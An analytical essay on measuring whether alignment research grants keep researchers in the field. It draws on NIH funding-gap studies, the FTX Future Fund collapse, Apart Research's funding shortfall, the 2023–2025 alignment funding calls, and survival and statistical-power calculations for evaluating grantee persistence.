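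Some of the disagreement also comes from what the researchers counted. RoRI looked at everything a scientist published, and a professor with a large group can take on a new subject without dropping any old ones. Suppose she publishes ten papers a year, each with a similarity of 0.10 to a call, and after the grant one of the ten scores 0.80. Her average rises only to 0.17, but a persistence rate would count her as having stayed, because she still works on the subject every year. Ideally, an evaluator of alignment grants would report both the average similarity and the persistence rate.

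### What the rejected applicants' move means

If rejected applicants move towards a subject as much as grantees do, the excess persistence is close to zero, however many grantees stay. The most obvious explanation for the rejected scientists' move is their own interest, since people apply to a call partly because they are already heading that way. In that case the call identified scientists who were changing direction but did not cause the change.

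Applying may also draw scientists into a subject, even if they don't win a grant. To write a serious proposal, a scientist has to read the literature, find collaborators and think of a project that could work. By the end they may have an idea they like and a colleague who wants to pursue it. If the proposal is rejected, they can send it to another funder or do a smaller version with money they already have. A call for proposals may also persuade scientists that the subject is going to be important, so that they expect more money and better jobs in it whether or not they win this time.

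These explanations have very different implications for the funder. Suppose a call funds 40 teams and rejects 260, and half of each group is working on the subject five years later. If all 150 of those teams were already interested, the call added nobody. If the call drew them to the subject, it added 150 teams, and the funder paid nothing for 130 of them beyond the cost of reading their applications. Comparing winners with losers gives an excess persistence of zero in both cases.

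The non-applicants in Mancuso and Broström's study help here, because the gap between applicants and non-applicants should include any effect of the call itself. It also includes the applicants' earlier interest. To help separate the two, an evaluator could check whether applicants' papers were already moving towards the subject in the years before the call came out. If the movement began only afterwards, the call looks more important. This isn't decisive, because people can become interested in a subject a year or two before they publish on it.

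For alignment, this means that the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call may have influenced some of the teams it rejected, which could also serve as a comparison group for its winners.

### How far this carries over to alignment

These findings apply best to established academics who take one alignment grant. A professor of formal verification, for example, is in much the same position as the British physicists. Her students, collaborators, reputation and most likely next funder are all in verification. Without more alignment funding, she will probably do less alignment work within a few years of the grant ending, and possibly none.

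These findings apply less well to people at the start of a career. The studies mostly follow lead scientists, who have an old subject to go back to, whereas a 24-year-old on a fellowship may have published nothing. Such people should be cheaper to recruit and perhaps more likely to stay, although none of these studies tests this.

As the field grows, more jobs and money raise the persistence rate, but they also give rejected applicants more ways in, so excess persistence may fall. A headcount could therefore make a call issued in 2023 or later look very successful even if the call made little difference to who ended up in the field. For the 2015 call, a headcount probably understates the effect, because the grantees who stayed had fewer other routes that could have kept them.

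Advice that works in a large field can also fail in a small one. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of what makes research teams' papers influential, warns that when targeted money draws scientists away from familiar areas, their work may have less impact. It also repeats an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund the people who already work on it. Myers is more optimistic about targeted grants, and thinks that attracting more productive scientists may more than make up for their extra cost. A cancer research funder can easily limit its grants to existing specialists, because there are thousands to choose from. Alignment had very few in 2015, so a funder that did the same would have run out of them quickly.

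Topic similarity would be less reliable in alignment, because the score depends on a subject keeping roughly the same vocabulary throughout the study, and alignment's has changed quickly. Someone who has worked on the problem continuously since 2015 might now write papers worded quite unlike the 2015 call. A researcher who makes chatbots better at following instructions might score highly against a recent call just because the word "alignment" has become common in that work. An evaluator could use the score to make a first list of who seems to have stayed, but someone who knows the field would have to read the borderline cases.

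The most serious gap in a study of lead scientists is that it leaves out students. In *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, Dugoua (2025) counts doctoral dissertations on energy technology from 1980 to 2020 to test whether money from the US Department of Energy increases the number of new scientists. Economic models of clean-energy policy often assume a fixed supply of researchers, so that subsidies can only move existing researchers from one subject to another.

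Somebody could do the same for alignment by counting dissertations at universities that received a grant and at similar universities that applied but didn't get one. The count would be small for the 2015 round and would leave out the many people who now enter the field through fellowships without writing a thesis. But it would include some of the junior researchers who were first authors on most of that round's papers.

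## What happens when the money stops suddenly

Most grants end on a date known years in advance, so it is hard to tell whether researchers left because the money ran out or had been planning to leave anyway. A sudden stop is easier to interpret because the researchers didn't choose the date and had little time to prepare. If similar researchers kept their funding, comparing the two groups comes close to an experiment.

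### Laboratories whose grants came late

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied sudden stops in funding for American medical research. It looked at the R01, NIH's main research grant, which usually lasts four or five years. A lead scientist can apply to renew it, but the new money sometimes arrives after the old money has run out. One common reason is that Congress passes the federal budget late, and NIH holds back some decisions until it knows what it can spend.

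Tham and colleagues studied only grants that NIH eventually renewed, so every interruption in funding was temporary. They counted a gap of 30 days or more as an interruption. About a fifth of the renewals between 2005 and 2018 had one, and the median interruption lasted 88 days.

To find out what happened to the people, they linked several sets of records:

1. NIH's public database gives the lead scientist on each renewed grant and the length of any gap.
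2. Payment records from 33 universities show everyone whom that scientist's NIH grants paid in the year before the old R01 expired. These people, from the professor to the technicians, count as the laboratory.
3. Confidential tax and earnings records at the US Census Bureau show where each person worked, and for how much, from 2005 to 2018.
4. The 2020 census shows who was still living in the country, and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, shows who was still publishing.

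The comparison group is people in laboratories whose R01s expired in the same year but whose new funding came on time. As with topic similarity, the effect is the change in one group minus the change in the other.

Scientists who have to revise and resubmit an application are more likely to face a funding gap, so gaps aren't purely bad luck. But the interrupted laboratories don't look like weaker groups, since they had published about 12 papers a year beforehand, compared with 9 for the others. The main results also held after Tham and colleagues adjusted for the number of resubmissions.

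An interruption in funding had no measurable effect on employment in laboratories with several R01 grants. In laboratories with only one, it raised the chance that a person had no US earnings by an average of three percentage points over the next five years. The share of people with no US earnings rose from 4.2% to 12.3% in the uninterrupted laboratories, so most of the people who stopped working in the US would have done so anyway. The effect also varied widely among the people in a laboratory.

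| Effect of an interruption in single-R01 laboratories | Lead scientists and other faculty | Doctoral students and postdocs | Staff and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 900 | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| Chance of having no US earnings | +0.3 points | +6.1 points | +2.6 points |
| Chance of working at a US university | −2.1 points | −5.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Earnings of those who kept working in the US | −5% | −20% | −34% |

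None of the faculty figures is distinguishable from zero. Most professors have a long-term contract, and their university pays at least part of their salary. Six lead scientists told Tham and colleagues that some professors worried constantly about funding gaps, but those professors still had jobs when the money came back.

Trainees did much worse. A funding interruption left about six more of every 100 without a job in the US. About four of those six were missing from the 2020 census, so they had probably left the country. Nearly all of the increase came from people who published nothing in a given year. A year without publications is stronger evidence that someone has left science when they have also lost their job.

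The evidence on staff is less clear, partly because the group includes technicians, research scientists and undergraduates, who have very different prospects. The increase in staff with no US earnings could be due to chance, but the fall in earnings is large and harder to attribute to chance. One lead scientist recalled a technician who had found another job by the time the laboratory's funding came through.

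Right after an interruption, people were about five percentage points less likely to work at a US university than people in uninterrupted laboratories. Two years later that difference had disappeared, because many people in the uninterrupted laboratories had also left. The difference in whether people had any US earnings lasted at least five years. A study of university jobs would therefore find a large effect after one year but might find none after three.

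The main lesson for measuring persistence is to count postdocs and technicians as well as lead scientists. Suppose a professor loses two postdocs and a technician during a three-month funding gap, then hires replacements when the grant arrives. A count of lead scientists or lead authors would miss all three departures, because she still has the same post, the same grant and a steady list of papers.

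Some of the people who leave stay in the field. One lead scientist said that other laboratories pick up good people, and staff and trainees whose funding was interrupted but who kept working in the US were somewhat more likely to move to a new university. In alignment, finding a new place depends on whether another group is hiring in the same few months, and there are far fewer groups.

The result for laboratories with several R01s is encouraging, though it may not carry over to alignment. A professor with two grants can move a postdoc from one to the other until the renewal comes. Both grants come from NIH, so the postdoc is protected by their different end dates. An alignment group with two grants from the same philanthropist is protected in this way if a decision is late, but not if the philanthropist runs out of money.

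### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, stopped paying in November 2022, when the exchange went bankrupt. The fund had launched that February, and by the end of June it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, spread over AI, biosecurity and other causes. Its team resigned within days of the collapse and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

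How much of the money was for AI safety depends on what counts as safety funding. Shortly after the collapse, the New York Times put FTX's grants and investments in AI-related companies, laboratories and individuals at more than $530 million, of which about $500 million had bought shares in Anthropic. Anthropic already had the cash, and the bankruptcy estate later sold the shares to other investors. That leaves roughly $30 million for everyone else, and no public account seems to show how much of it the fund had paid rather than only promised.

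Grantees could also lose money they had already received, because the estate tried to recover some of what FTX had given away. It investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, agreed to return about $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX in 2022. A grantee in this position has to plan without further payments and keep the last one in reserve.

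Other funders replaced part of the money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, but it also raised its standard for new grants in this area because less money was now available. Nonlinear, a small non-profit, offered emergency grants of less than $10,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which might have been an obvious place for individuals to apply, was short of money itself.

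Some grantees clearly carried on. The Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. There doesn't seem to be a list of the projects that closed or shrank. Kidd told Haimes that MATS was one of the few projects from the summer of 2022 to survive. That is one person's recollection, and MATS never took FTX money, so it isn't evidence of how FTX's grantees fared.

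An evaluator could still use the collapse to estimate how losing a grant affects whether people keep working on alignment. By November 2022, some grantees had received all their money, while others had been promised money but had received none. The bankruptcy had nothing to do with the quality of their work, so the two groups should be fairly similar, apart from when they applied and how the fund had scheduled their payments. The evaluator could compare how many people in each group work on alignment today.

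The answer would probably understate the harm of an ordinary stop in funding, because the surge of interest in AI risk in 2023 created alignment jobs that some people who had lost grants could take.

### Apart Research

In mid-2025, Apart Research, which trains newcomers through weekend research competitions and longer fellowships, launched a public appeal on Manifund because its funding was due to run out in June. It asked for $954,800 to pay eight full-time staff and run its programmes for a year. It estimated that $238,700 would cover three months, and that $120,000 would keep the organisation open but force it to cut staff and all its programmes.

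Apart Research suddenly needed funding after the Long-Term Future Fund turned down its grant application. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* (2025), Apart's team told a donor that they had been confident of the grant because they had done better than expected with the last one. They said their application was the second-highest rated of those their contact at the fund had handled, but the fund couldn't afford a grant of that size. Open Philanthropy had given Apart a few smaller grants over the years and hadn't withdrawn any funding, but it never became the large funder that Apart had hoped for.

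Apart also listed its own mistakes. It had planned its growth by assuming its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and had treated past results as a guide to what funders would do next. It thought it should have spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London. The budget in the appeal was about 40% higher than the $680,000 Apart had raised over the previous year, so part of the shortfall was for a larger organisation than its funders had so far paid for.

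Apart was short of general funding for the staff who find and train people, which it believed came mostly from three funders. It described money for specific research projects as "quite generous and available". A grantee can have plenty of project money and still be unable to keep the team that lasting capacity depends on.

According to Manifund, Apart's appeal raised about $135,000 on the site, or 14% of its goal. Four regrantors gave $115,000 of that, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo. The Manifund sum only just passed Apart's lowest target and would have fallen well short without Ngo's donation. Apart also took donations through its own website, so the full total was higher.

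Apart Research survived but shrank. In November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number budgeted in the appeal, and was asking for money to hire again.

| | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 8 (budgeted) | about 4 |
| Participants in weekend events, to date | over 3,500 | over 5,000 |
| People in the follow-on "Studio" programme since December 2024 | 40 | 45 |
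| Fellows, to date | 105 | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed papers, to date | 22 | 22 |

The weekend events kept growing, partly because Apart ran one with BlueDot Impact that had over 1,000 participants. The Studio, which helps people turn a weekend's idea into a research proposal, took 40 people in about its first six months but only five people in roughly the next five months. Programmes like the Studio need staff time for each participant, while a weekend event can take hundreds more people at little extra cost. The last two rows are less reliable. In the same post, Apart reported a new conference paper that the total of 22 apparently leaves out, so it may not have updated the number of fellows either.

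Apart Research says its founder, Esben Kran, became chairman of the board and interim chief executive around the time of the appeal, while the organisation looked for a successor. He was also building a for-profit sister company. At least two of the six people named in the appeal as key team members still worked at Apart in 2026, since *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) gives it as their employer. That hackathon was scheduled for April. Apart's latest listing, *AI Collusion Research Sprint*, advertises another event for 23–25 October 2026.

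This looks similar to the interrupted laboratories, where senior people stayed while the team shrank. But it is weaker evidence, because Apart's funders had reviewed its plans and decided not to fund them, whereas NIH had approved every grant in the laboratory study. Apart has not reported where its former staff went. If they moved to other safety organisations, the field lost training capacity but kept the people.

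Other training organisations fared worse. Arkose, a non-profit that tried to interest experienced machine learning professionals in safety research, closed for lack of funding. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-to-one calls with 311 of them, and 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. When Arkose announced the closure, a reader asked whether it had tracked their later careers.

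AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects online, had to freeze a year's salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator, one of the people who knew how to run the camp, left. It then told donors that a tenth camp depended on their support, and that camp did go ahead.

### Longer awards and bridge funding

If sudden funding stops drive researchers out of the field, funders could make awards longer or pay grantees between grants. Longer awards appeal to many funders for other reasons too. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, extended its grants from five years to seven, partly to let scientists take more risks.

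Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed professors at major American research universities. They offered each professor an imaginary grant of random size and length and asked how it would change the professor's work. Possible answers included taking on riskier projects, working faster and moving to subjects further from their current research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. The larger the grant, the more likely professors were to expand existing projects rather than try something less familiar.

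All these effects were small. Making a grant 15–30% longer or larger, a realistic change for a funder, changed a professor's chance of choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design matters more for who applies than for what the winners do.

They also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. They described the value of a grant of *A* dollars over *D* years as:

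*value = A^γ × D^(1−γ)*

The estimate of γ was about 0.8, so a 1% increase in grant money is worth about four times as much to a professor as a 1% increase in grant length. The average professor would give up roughly $50,000 for an extra year. By this formula, a professor would value the median grant at these universities, $300,000 over three years, the same as about $279,000 over four.

The second version pays for less research each year, about $70,000 instead of $100,000. The survey's "longer award" is therefore mostly the same money spread over more years, which would not help a postdoc who needs a full salary. More years at full salary would help, but each would cost much more than $50,000.

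Professors are also poorly placed to judge the risk of a gap in funding. Myers and Tham suggest that professors care little about the length of any one grant because they expect to find other funding. The late-renewal study shows that professors can usually wait for a late renewal, but trainees and staff lose their jobs in the meantime. Trainees might well have valued an extra year of funding more highly if they had answered the survey.

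Longer awards may not keep people on the funder's subject either. Myers and Tham describe an earlier study by Azoulay and colleagues, which found that scientists with Howard Hughes grants were more likely to change research direction than comparable scientists with NIH grants. The Howard Hughes grants were longer, larger and more flexible, so it's unclear from the study which of these made the difference. But a researcher with seven years of secure funding has more freedom to leave alignment as well as to pursue it.

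Longer grants also support fewer people. With $1.2 million, a funder could give 12 people $100,000 for one year or four people the same salary for three years. Both options fund the same amount of research time. Even if all four people on long awards stay in the field afterwards, the short awards keep more people in it if at least five of the 12 stay. The long awards do better only if most people on short ones leave, or if they attract people who would not give up a permanent job for one year of funding. The second condition is quite plausible for mid-career newcomers, the people the Alignment Project invited.

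Bridge funding is cheaper because it covers only the months between grants. Alignment funders already provide some. Manifund's regrantors gave about $18,000 in 2025 to the maintainers of TransformerLens, software for studying the insides of language models, and $150,000 in April 2026 to Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney. The lead scientists who spoke to Tham and colleagues said their universities might offer bridge funding, but usually too little to keep their staff. A grants administrator said universities preferred to use it for one-off purchases such as equipment.

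The timing of funding may matter as much as the amount. Tham and colleagues found that gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that people begin to leave as soon as their next salary is in doubt. One laboratory's union contract required it to warn staff six months ahead if it hadn't secured their funding. A bridge grant that arrives a month after the money runs out may therefore come too late, while a firm decision half a year earlier could save as many jobs at almost no cost. The Future of Life Institute paid multi-year grants one year at a time, which left its grantees uncertain about their funding every year.

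This evidence doesn't justify giving bridge money to every group that loses its funding. All the laboratories in the late-renewal study eventually won their renewal, but only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year. Paying people to wait for a grant that never comes only delays their departure, and the funder may have had good reasons to say no. The study also didn't compare laboratories that received bridge money with similar ones that received none.

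No alignment funder seems to have tested either remedy. One could do so quite cheaply by promising a random half of its grantees, at the start of their awards, an extra six months' salary if they haven't found their next position when the money ends. It would then need to check what the students and staff on those grants, as well as the lead researchers, were working on two years later.

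## The alignment calls of 2023–2025 and when they can be judged

Between February 2023 and July 2025, funders opened five sizeable calls for research on alignment or related subjects. Through them, they have funded at least 130 projects and rejected more than 3,000 applicants, so these calls offer a much better chance of measuring persistence than the 2015 call did. But hardly any of the awards ended long enough ago to judge, and some funders haven't published end dates.

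### The five calls

| Call | Money | Awards | Award date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned; $10.9 million in the first round | 11 in the first round | Probably autumn 2023 | Up to three or four years |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | 50 | From April 2024 | One or two years |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, including over $5 million for the 2025 group | 11 in the 2025 group | Second half of 2025 | Not published |
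| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety | About $40 million planned | Unclear | From 2025 | Unclear |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 | First half of 2026 | Not published |

The Open Philanthropy figure is what it planned to spend when it opened the call in February 2025, and the final total may differ.

The US National Science Foundation's (NSF) *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call (2023) allowed up to three years for projects of up to $800,000, and up to four years for larger ones of up to $1.5 million. It set aside half the money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2023, so the first awards probably began around then. A second round had a deadline in January 2024. NSF has since archived the call, which means only that it no longer takes applications.

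OpenAI's call was more plainly about alignment. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, partly funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $100,000 to $2 million to laboratories, non-profits and individuals, and one-year fellowships worth $150,000 to graduate students. The University of Technology Sydney told its researchers that projects would last one or two years. According to *Research Highlight*, a profile of a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 applicants. The average award was about $200,000.

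The calls differ a good deal in how useful they are for studying new entrants. OpenAI said that applicants needed no alignment experience and that it was actively looking for people who wanted to try the field for the first time. UK AISI also invited newcomers. The AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies and philanthropists, paid several organisations already in the field. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs the fund, lists Apollo Research and FAR.AI among the 11 recipients. Going by their titles, about seven of the 11 projects concern biological or cyber risks, so very few of these grantees could provide evidence about alignment work.

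NSF's call may also cover more than alignment. It asked for systems that stay safe in conditions their designers didn't foresee, and most of the 11 projects NSF announced are about robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods of control. Only two of the summaries, from Harvard and from a team at UCLA and the University of Illinois, are mainly about whether generative AI does what people intend. Whether the other nine projects count as alignment depends on the definition, as it did for the robustness projects of 2015.

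Researchers could still present old work in new words, but doing so would have taken more effort than under the 2015 call. NSF ruled out proposals that would improve safety only as a side effect of making a system more accurate, and it required a separate safety plan in every application.

The calls share donors, so a researcher who moves from one to another isn't always moving to an independent funder. OpenAI put money into the Fast Grants, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Schmidt or his philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, supported the same three. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to NSF's programme, a quarter of the planned total, and then ran its own call.

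None of the five funders seems to have published a follow-up of its recipients. In its guidance, OpenAI asked recipients for a short email every quarter and public results at the end of the grant, but nothing after that. It described the student fellowship as lasting one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue it. In 2026 it launched a new pilot fellowship, so the old one probably did not continue in its original form.

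### Working out the date

The earliest fair date for judging whether someone has stayed is:

*start of award + length of award + publication delay + follow-up window*

The publication delay is the time it takes for an award's last results to come out. Half a year is reasonable for machine learning, where researchers usually post papers online before a conference accepts them. The follow-up window should be long enough for researchers to use up leftover money and finish remaining projects, and two years is a reasonable choice.

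A one-year award that began in April 2024 ended in April 2025. Its last papers should have appeared by October 2025, and the two-year window closes in October 2027. A three-year award that began in the same month ends in April 2027, and its window closes in October 2029. The same calculation for the calls above gives the following dates.

| Award | Ends | Earliest fair date | Usable follow-up by December 2026 |
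|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grant, one year from April 2024 | April 2025 | October 2027 | 14 months |
| Fast Grant, two years from April 2024 | April 2026 | October 2028 | 2 months |
| NSF, three years from October 2023 | October 2026 | April 2029 | None |
| NSF, four years from October 2023 | October 2027 | April 2030 | None |
| Alignment Project, assuming two years from mid-2026 | Mid-2028 | End of 2030 | None |

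If a four-year NSF award from the second round began in autumn 2024, it would not be due for assessment until spring 2031, eight years after the call opened. Few people at a funder stay in one job that long.

An evaluator who asks people what they are working on, instead of counting papers, can skip the publication delay and check the one-year Fast Grants in April 2027. Other checks may need to happen later, because American universities often get extra time to spend what is left of a federal grant. An evaluator should therefore use the date the money ran out.

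The half-year delay would also be much too short for some Alignment Project grantees. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI. Economics journals can take years to publish an article, so an evaluator would have to count working papers. Otherwise, the economists would appear idle during the window and busy just after it.

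For doctoral students, the two-year window should probably start when they finish the doctorate. A student who takes a one-year fellowship in the second year of a thesis will usually finish the thesis on the same subject, whether or not any alignment money remains, so the window could end before the student has had a real chance to leave alignment.

### Cases that haven't finished

Evaluators won't want to wait until 2031, and they don't have to if they handle unfinished, or censored, cases properly.

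In an invented cohort of ten grantees with a two-year follow-up window, six awards ended two years ago and four ended one year ago. One person from each group left the field in the first year after their award, and one more from the older group left in the second year. So three people have left, four have stayed for the full two years, and three are censored, meaning they stayed for the one year that could be observed.

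| Treatment of the three unfinished cases | Two-year persistence rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as stayers | 70% |
| Count them as leavers | 40% |
| Leave them out | 57% |
| Survival estimate | 64% |

Counting recent grantees as stayers is too generous, because it assumes that none of them will leave next year. Counting them as leavers lowers the programme's figure just because it made awards recently. Leaving them out also gives too low a figure here, because it removes the recent grantees who stayed and keeps the one who left.

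A survival estimate, a method that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, includes each person for as long as somebody observed them. It multiplies together the share who stay through each year:

*persistence after two years = (1 − leavers in year 1 / people observed in year 1) × (1 − leavers in year 2 / people observed in year 2)*

All ten people were observed in the first year and two left, so the first bracket is 0.8. Only five entered the second year, because three of the eight still in the field haven't reached it yet. One of the five left, so the second bracket is also 0.8, and the product is 0.64.

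The estimate depends on those three people behaving in their second year as the older group did in theirs. That is doubtful in alignment, where the supply of jobs and grants can change a lot in a year. The group is also so small that one more departure among the five would have changed the estimate to 48%.

People whom an evaluator can't find are not censored in this sense, since they may be missing because they left. They need upper and lower bounds like those for the MATS alumni who didn't answer the survey. A basic survival estimate also treats leaving as permanent, although researchers sometimes return after a blank year. Counting someone as having left only after a year without alignment work would reduce that error but delay the answer.

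At the end of 2026, most grantees from these five calls will still have running awards. They will contribute nothing to the estimate, because follow-up starts only when an award ends.

### What the finished grants can show by December 2026

The one-year Fast Grants are the only awards here with a known end date and enough elapsed time to be useful. By December 2026, an evaluator could look for alignment work that recipients first posted after October 2025, which would give a continuation rate for about one year instead of two. Universities have named some of the recipients, and four cases suggest what such a check would find.

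Zhiyuan Li, the subject of the TTIC profile, and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton received a joint grant in April 2024 to study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong "student" model learns from a weaker "teacher" and outperforms it. This matters for alignment because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Li and Arora co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), first posted in March 2025. The paper proves that the effect can arise in very simple models just because the student is larger, and that there are limits to how far the student can surpass its teacher.

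The two professors did alignment research after winning the grant. But the paper came out 11 months after the award, when they were probably still on the grant, so it can't show that they kept working on alignment after the grant ended. According to TTIC, Li was also working on why very large models generalise well, so the new subject was close to his existing work. If he publishes on it again in 2027, an evaluator would have to decide whether that is persistence or just the natural course of his research.

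The other well-documented case is Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student supervised by Philip Torr, who holds a chair in computer vision and machine learning. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), a Fast Grant supports Venhoff's research agenda, and his ideas formed the core of the proposal. The grant was for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

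Venhoff was still working on interpretability when he and Torr published a paper with others at a major machine learning conference in 2026. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with versions trained to reason step by step. It built a hybrid in which the ordinary model wrote the text and signals from the reasoning model determined when to push it towards a particular kind of step, such as checking a result. The hybrid recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the two models when the reasoning model had been trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward), but only about 11% when it had learned by imitating another model's answers.

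A simple count would include Venhoff among those who stayed in alignment. He and his colleagues first posted the paper in October 2025, less than a year after Oxford announced the grant, and he gave Oxford as his affiliation. In the acknowledgements, they thank MATS for supporting the research but don't mention OpenAI. Venhoff may well have a long career in alignment, but when the paper was posted he hadn't yet had to choose one without a grant, a fellowship or a thesis to finish.

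It's also debatable how much of the paper is about alignment. Venhoff and colleagues say their goal is to advance machine learning, and suggest the findings could make reasoning models cheaper to develop. They mention alignment as one area where the method might help.

Less is public about the other two. The University of Virginia reports that Yu Meng received a $200,000 Fast Grant, partly to compare human-generated and AI-generated training data. *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* describes a $133,000 grant to Chien-Ju Ho of Washington University in St. Louis to find out when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. The university doesn't name the programme, but the subject was a Fast Grants priority.

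That makes four awards out of 50, all to academics whose employers announced them. OpenAI also offered grants to independent researchers. They are more likely to have left the field, because they have no salary to fall back on, and are much harder to find, because they have no press office.

### New money keeps arriving

If a check in October 2027 finds that 80% of the people with one-year Fast Grants still work on alignment, that alone won't show that a single year of funding built lasting capacity. Alignment budgets grew quickly after those grants ended, and many grantees could have replaced one award with another.

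Open Philanthropy's 2025 call opened two months before the first one-year Fast Grants ended. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025, and UK AISI planned to take applications for another round in summer 2026. Fellowships have also multiplied. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025) reports a second group of 32 Anthropic fellows, and OpenAI now runs a pilot fellowship.

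Surya Ganguli of Stanford is an example of this among senior academics. Open Philanthropy lists him among the recipients of an earlier alignment call, worth $15.7 million in total, for work on interpretability. He and his colleague Eva Silverstein now have an Alignment Project award for a training method that should make AI systems more predictable. A persistence study of the earlier call would correctly count him as a stayer, but it couldn't show whether he would be doing this work if UK AISI had turned him down.

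Students can make the same move. The Virginia Tech fellow, Bilgehan Sel, was a doctoral student when he won his place at Anthropic. His university also shares one of the NSF awards, though its announcement doesn't connect him with that project. If he had worked on it, a check of only NSF's lead researchers would leave him out, but one that included students would count him as still working on alignment, with Anthropic's money.

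Very few of these grantees have faced a real end of alignment funding. Measuring persistence from the end of a person's last alignment grant would understate how often the average grantee would continue without funding. It selects people whom every alignment funder has stopped paying, and some of them will have lost their funding because reviewers thought their work was weak. Measuring from the end of the original award overstates persistence. Reporting both rates would at least give a range.

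Recording who pays each stayer would also help, because a professor on a third alignment grant is weaker evidence of lasting capacity than one on a university salary. If alignment budgets ever fall sharply, a check made afterward will be far more informative than any made now.

### A test with the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project offers the best available comparison group. UK AISI received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. It worked with the shortlisted teams on their plans and budgets, sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60. The other 41 teams wanted to do alignment research at the same time, had passed the same first review and had a detailed project ready to start.

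An evaluator could follow up with the lead researchers on all 101 proposals and compare the shares of funded and unfunded researchers who work on alignment. Unfunded researchers have no award end date, so the evaluator would have to check both groups on the same date, around the end of 2030 if the awards last two years.

The difficulty is the small number of people. The smallest difference that a comparison of two groups is likely to detect is roughly:

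*(1.96 + 0.84) × √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]*

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the groups, and *p* is the share of all 101 who stay. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often a test finds a difference that isn't there. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning that the test would catch a real difference of this size four times out of five. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so the cautious choice is 50%, which gives the largest answer:

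1. 1/60 + 1/41 = 0.0411
2. 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.0411 = 0.0103
3. √0.0103 = 0.101
4. 2.8 × 0.101 = 0.28

The test would probably miss any difference below about 28 percentage points. If 40% of the unfunded researchers stayed, about 68% of the funded ones would have to stay for the evaluator to expect to detect the difference. A grant that raised persistence by 15 points would be a success by most standards. But if 70% of funded and 55% of unfunded researchers stayed, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 34 points, and a careless reader would conclude that the grants had no effect.

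Some changes to the design would help, but none of them solves the problem.

| Comparison | Smallest difference it would probably detect |
|---|---|
| 60 funded and 41 unfunded from the shortlist | 28 points |
| 60 funded and all 740 or so unfunded applicants | 19 points |
| Two rounds the size of the first, using the shortlists | 20 points |
| Three people from each shortlisted team | about 23 points |
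| The 27 funded teams nearest the cut-off and 41 unfunded | 35 points |

Adding every rejected applicant to the comparison group adds limited statistical power because there are still only 60 funded teams. It also weakens the comparison, since UK AISI judged most of those applicants less promising at the first stage. An evaluator would need about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

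Following three people from each team, such as the lead researcher and two students or postdocs, would triple the headcount. But teammates tend to stay or leave together because they share a supervisor and a subject. The table's figure of 23 points assumes a correlation of 0.5 between teammates, so three of them provide about as much information as one and a half independent people. This design would also include junior researchers, whose careers a grant is most likely to change. It would work only if the unfunded teams had already named their junior members, and many applicants plan to hire them after they win.

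The last row is for an evaluator who prefers a fair comparison to a large one. The closest matches for the 41 unfunded teams are the funded teams that only just got in. UK AISI may have had many of these, because its budget grew from £15 million to £27 million after the launch. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's contribution, about £5.6 million, let the round fund more of the projects already reviewed. At an average of £450,000 a project, the extra £12 million would cover about 27 projects. If UK AISI funded proposals in order of merit, those 27 probably got their awards because of the new money and ranked not far above the teams that missed out.

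Even a perfect comparison of these teams would measure only the effect of the money, because all 101 got help from UK AISI with their plans. Some of the 41 teams it turned down may also have gone ahead with another funder or applied again in 2026. In Sweden, losing applicants moved towards a call's subject as much as the winners did, so the difference between winning and losing teams is quite likely to be small here too.

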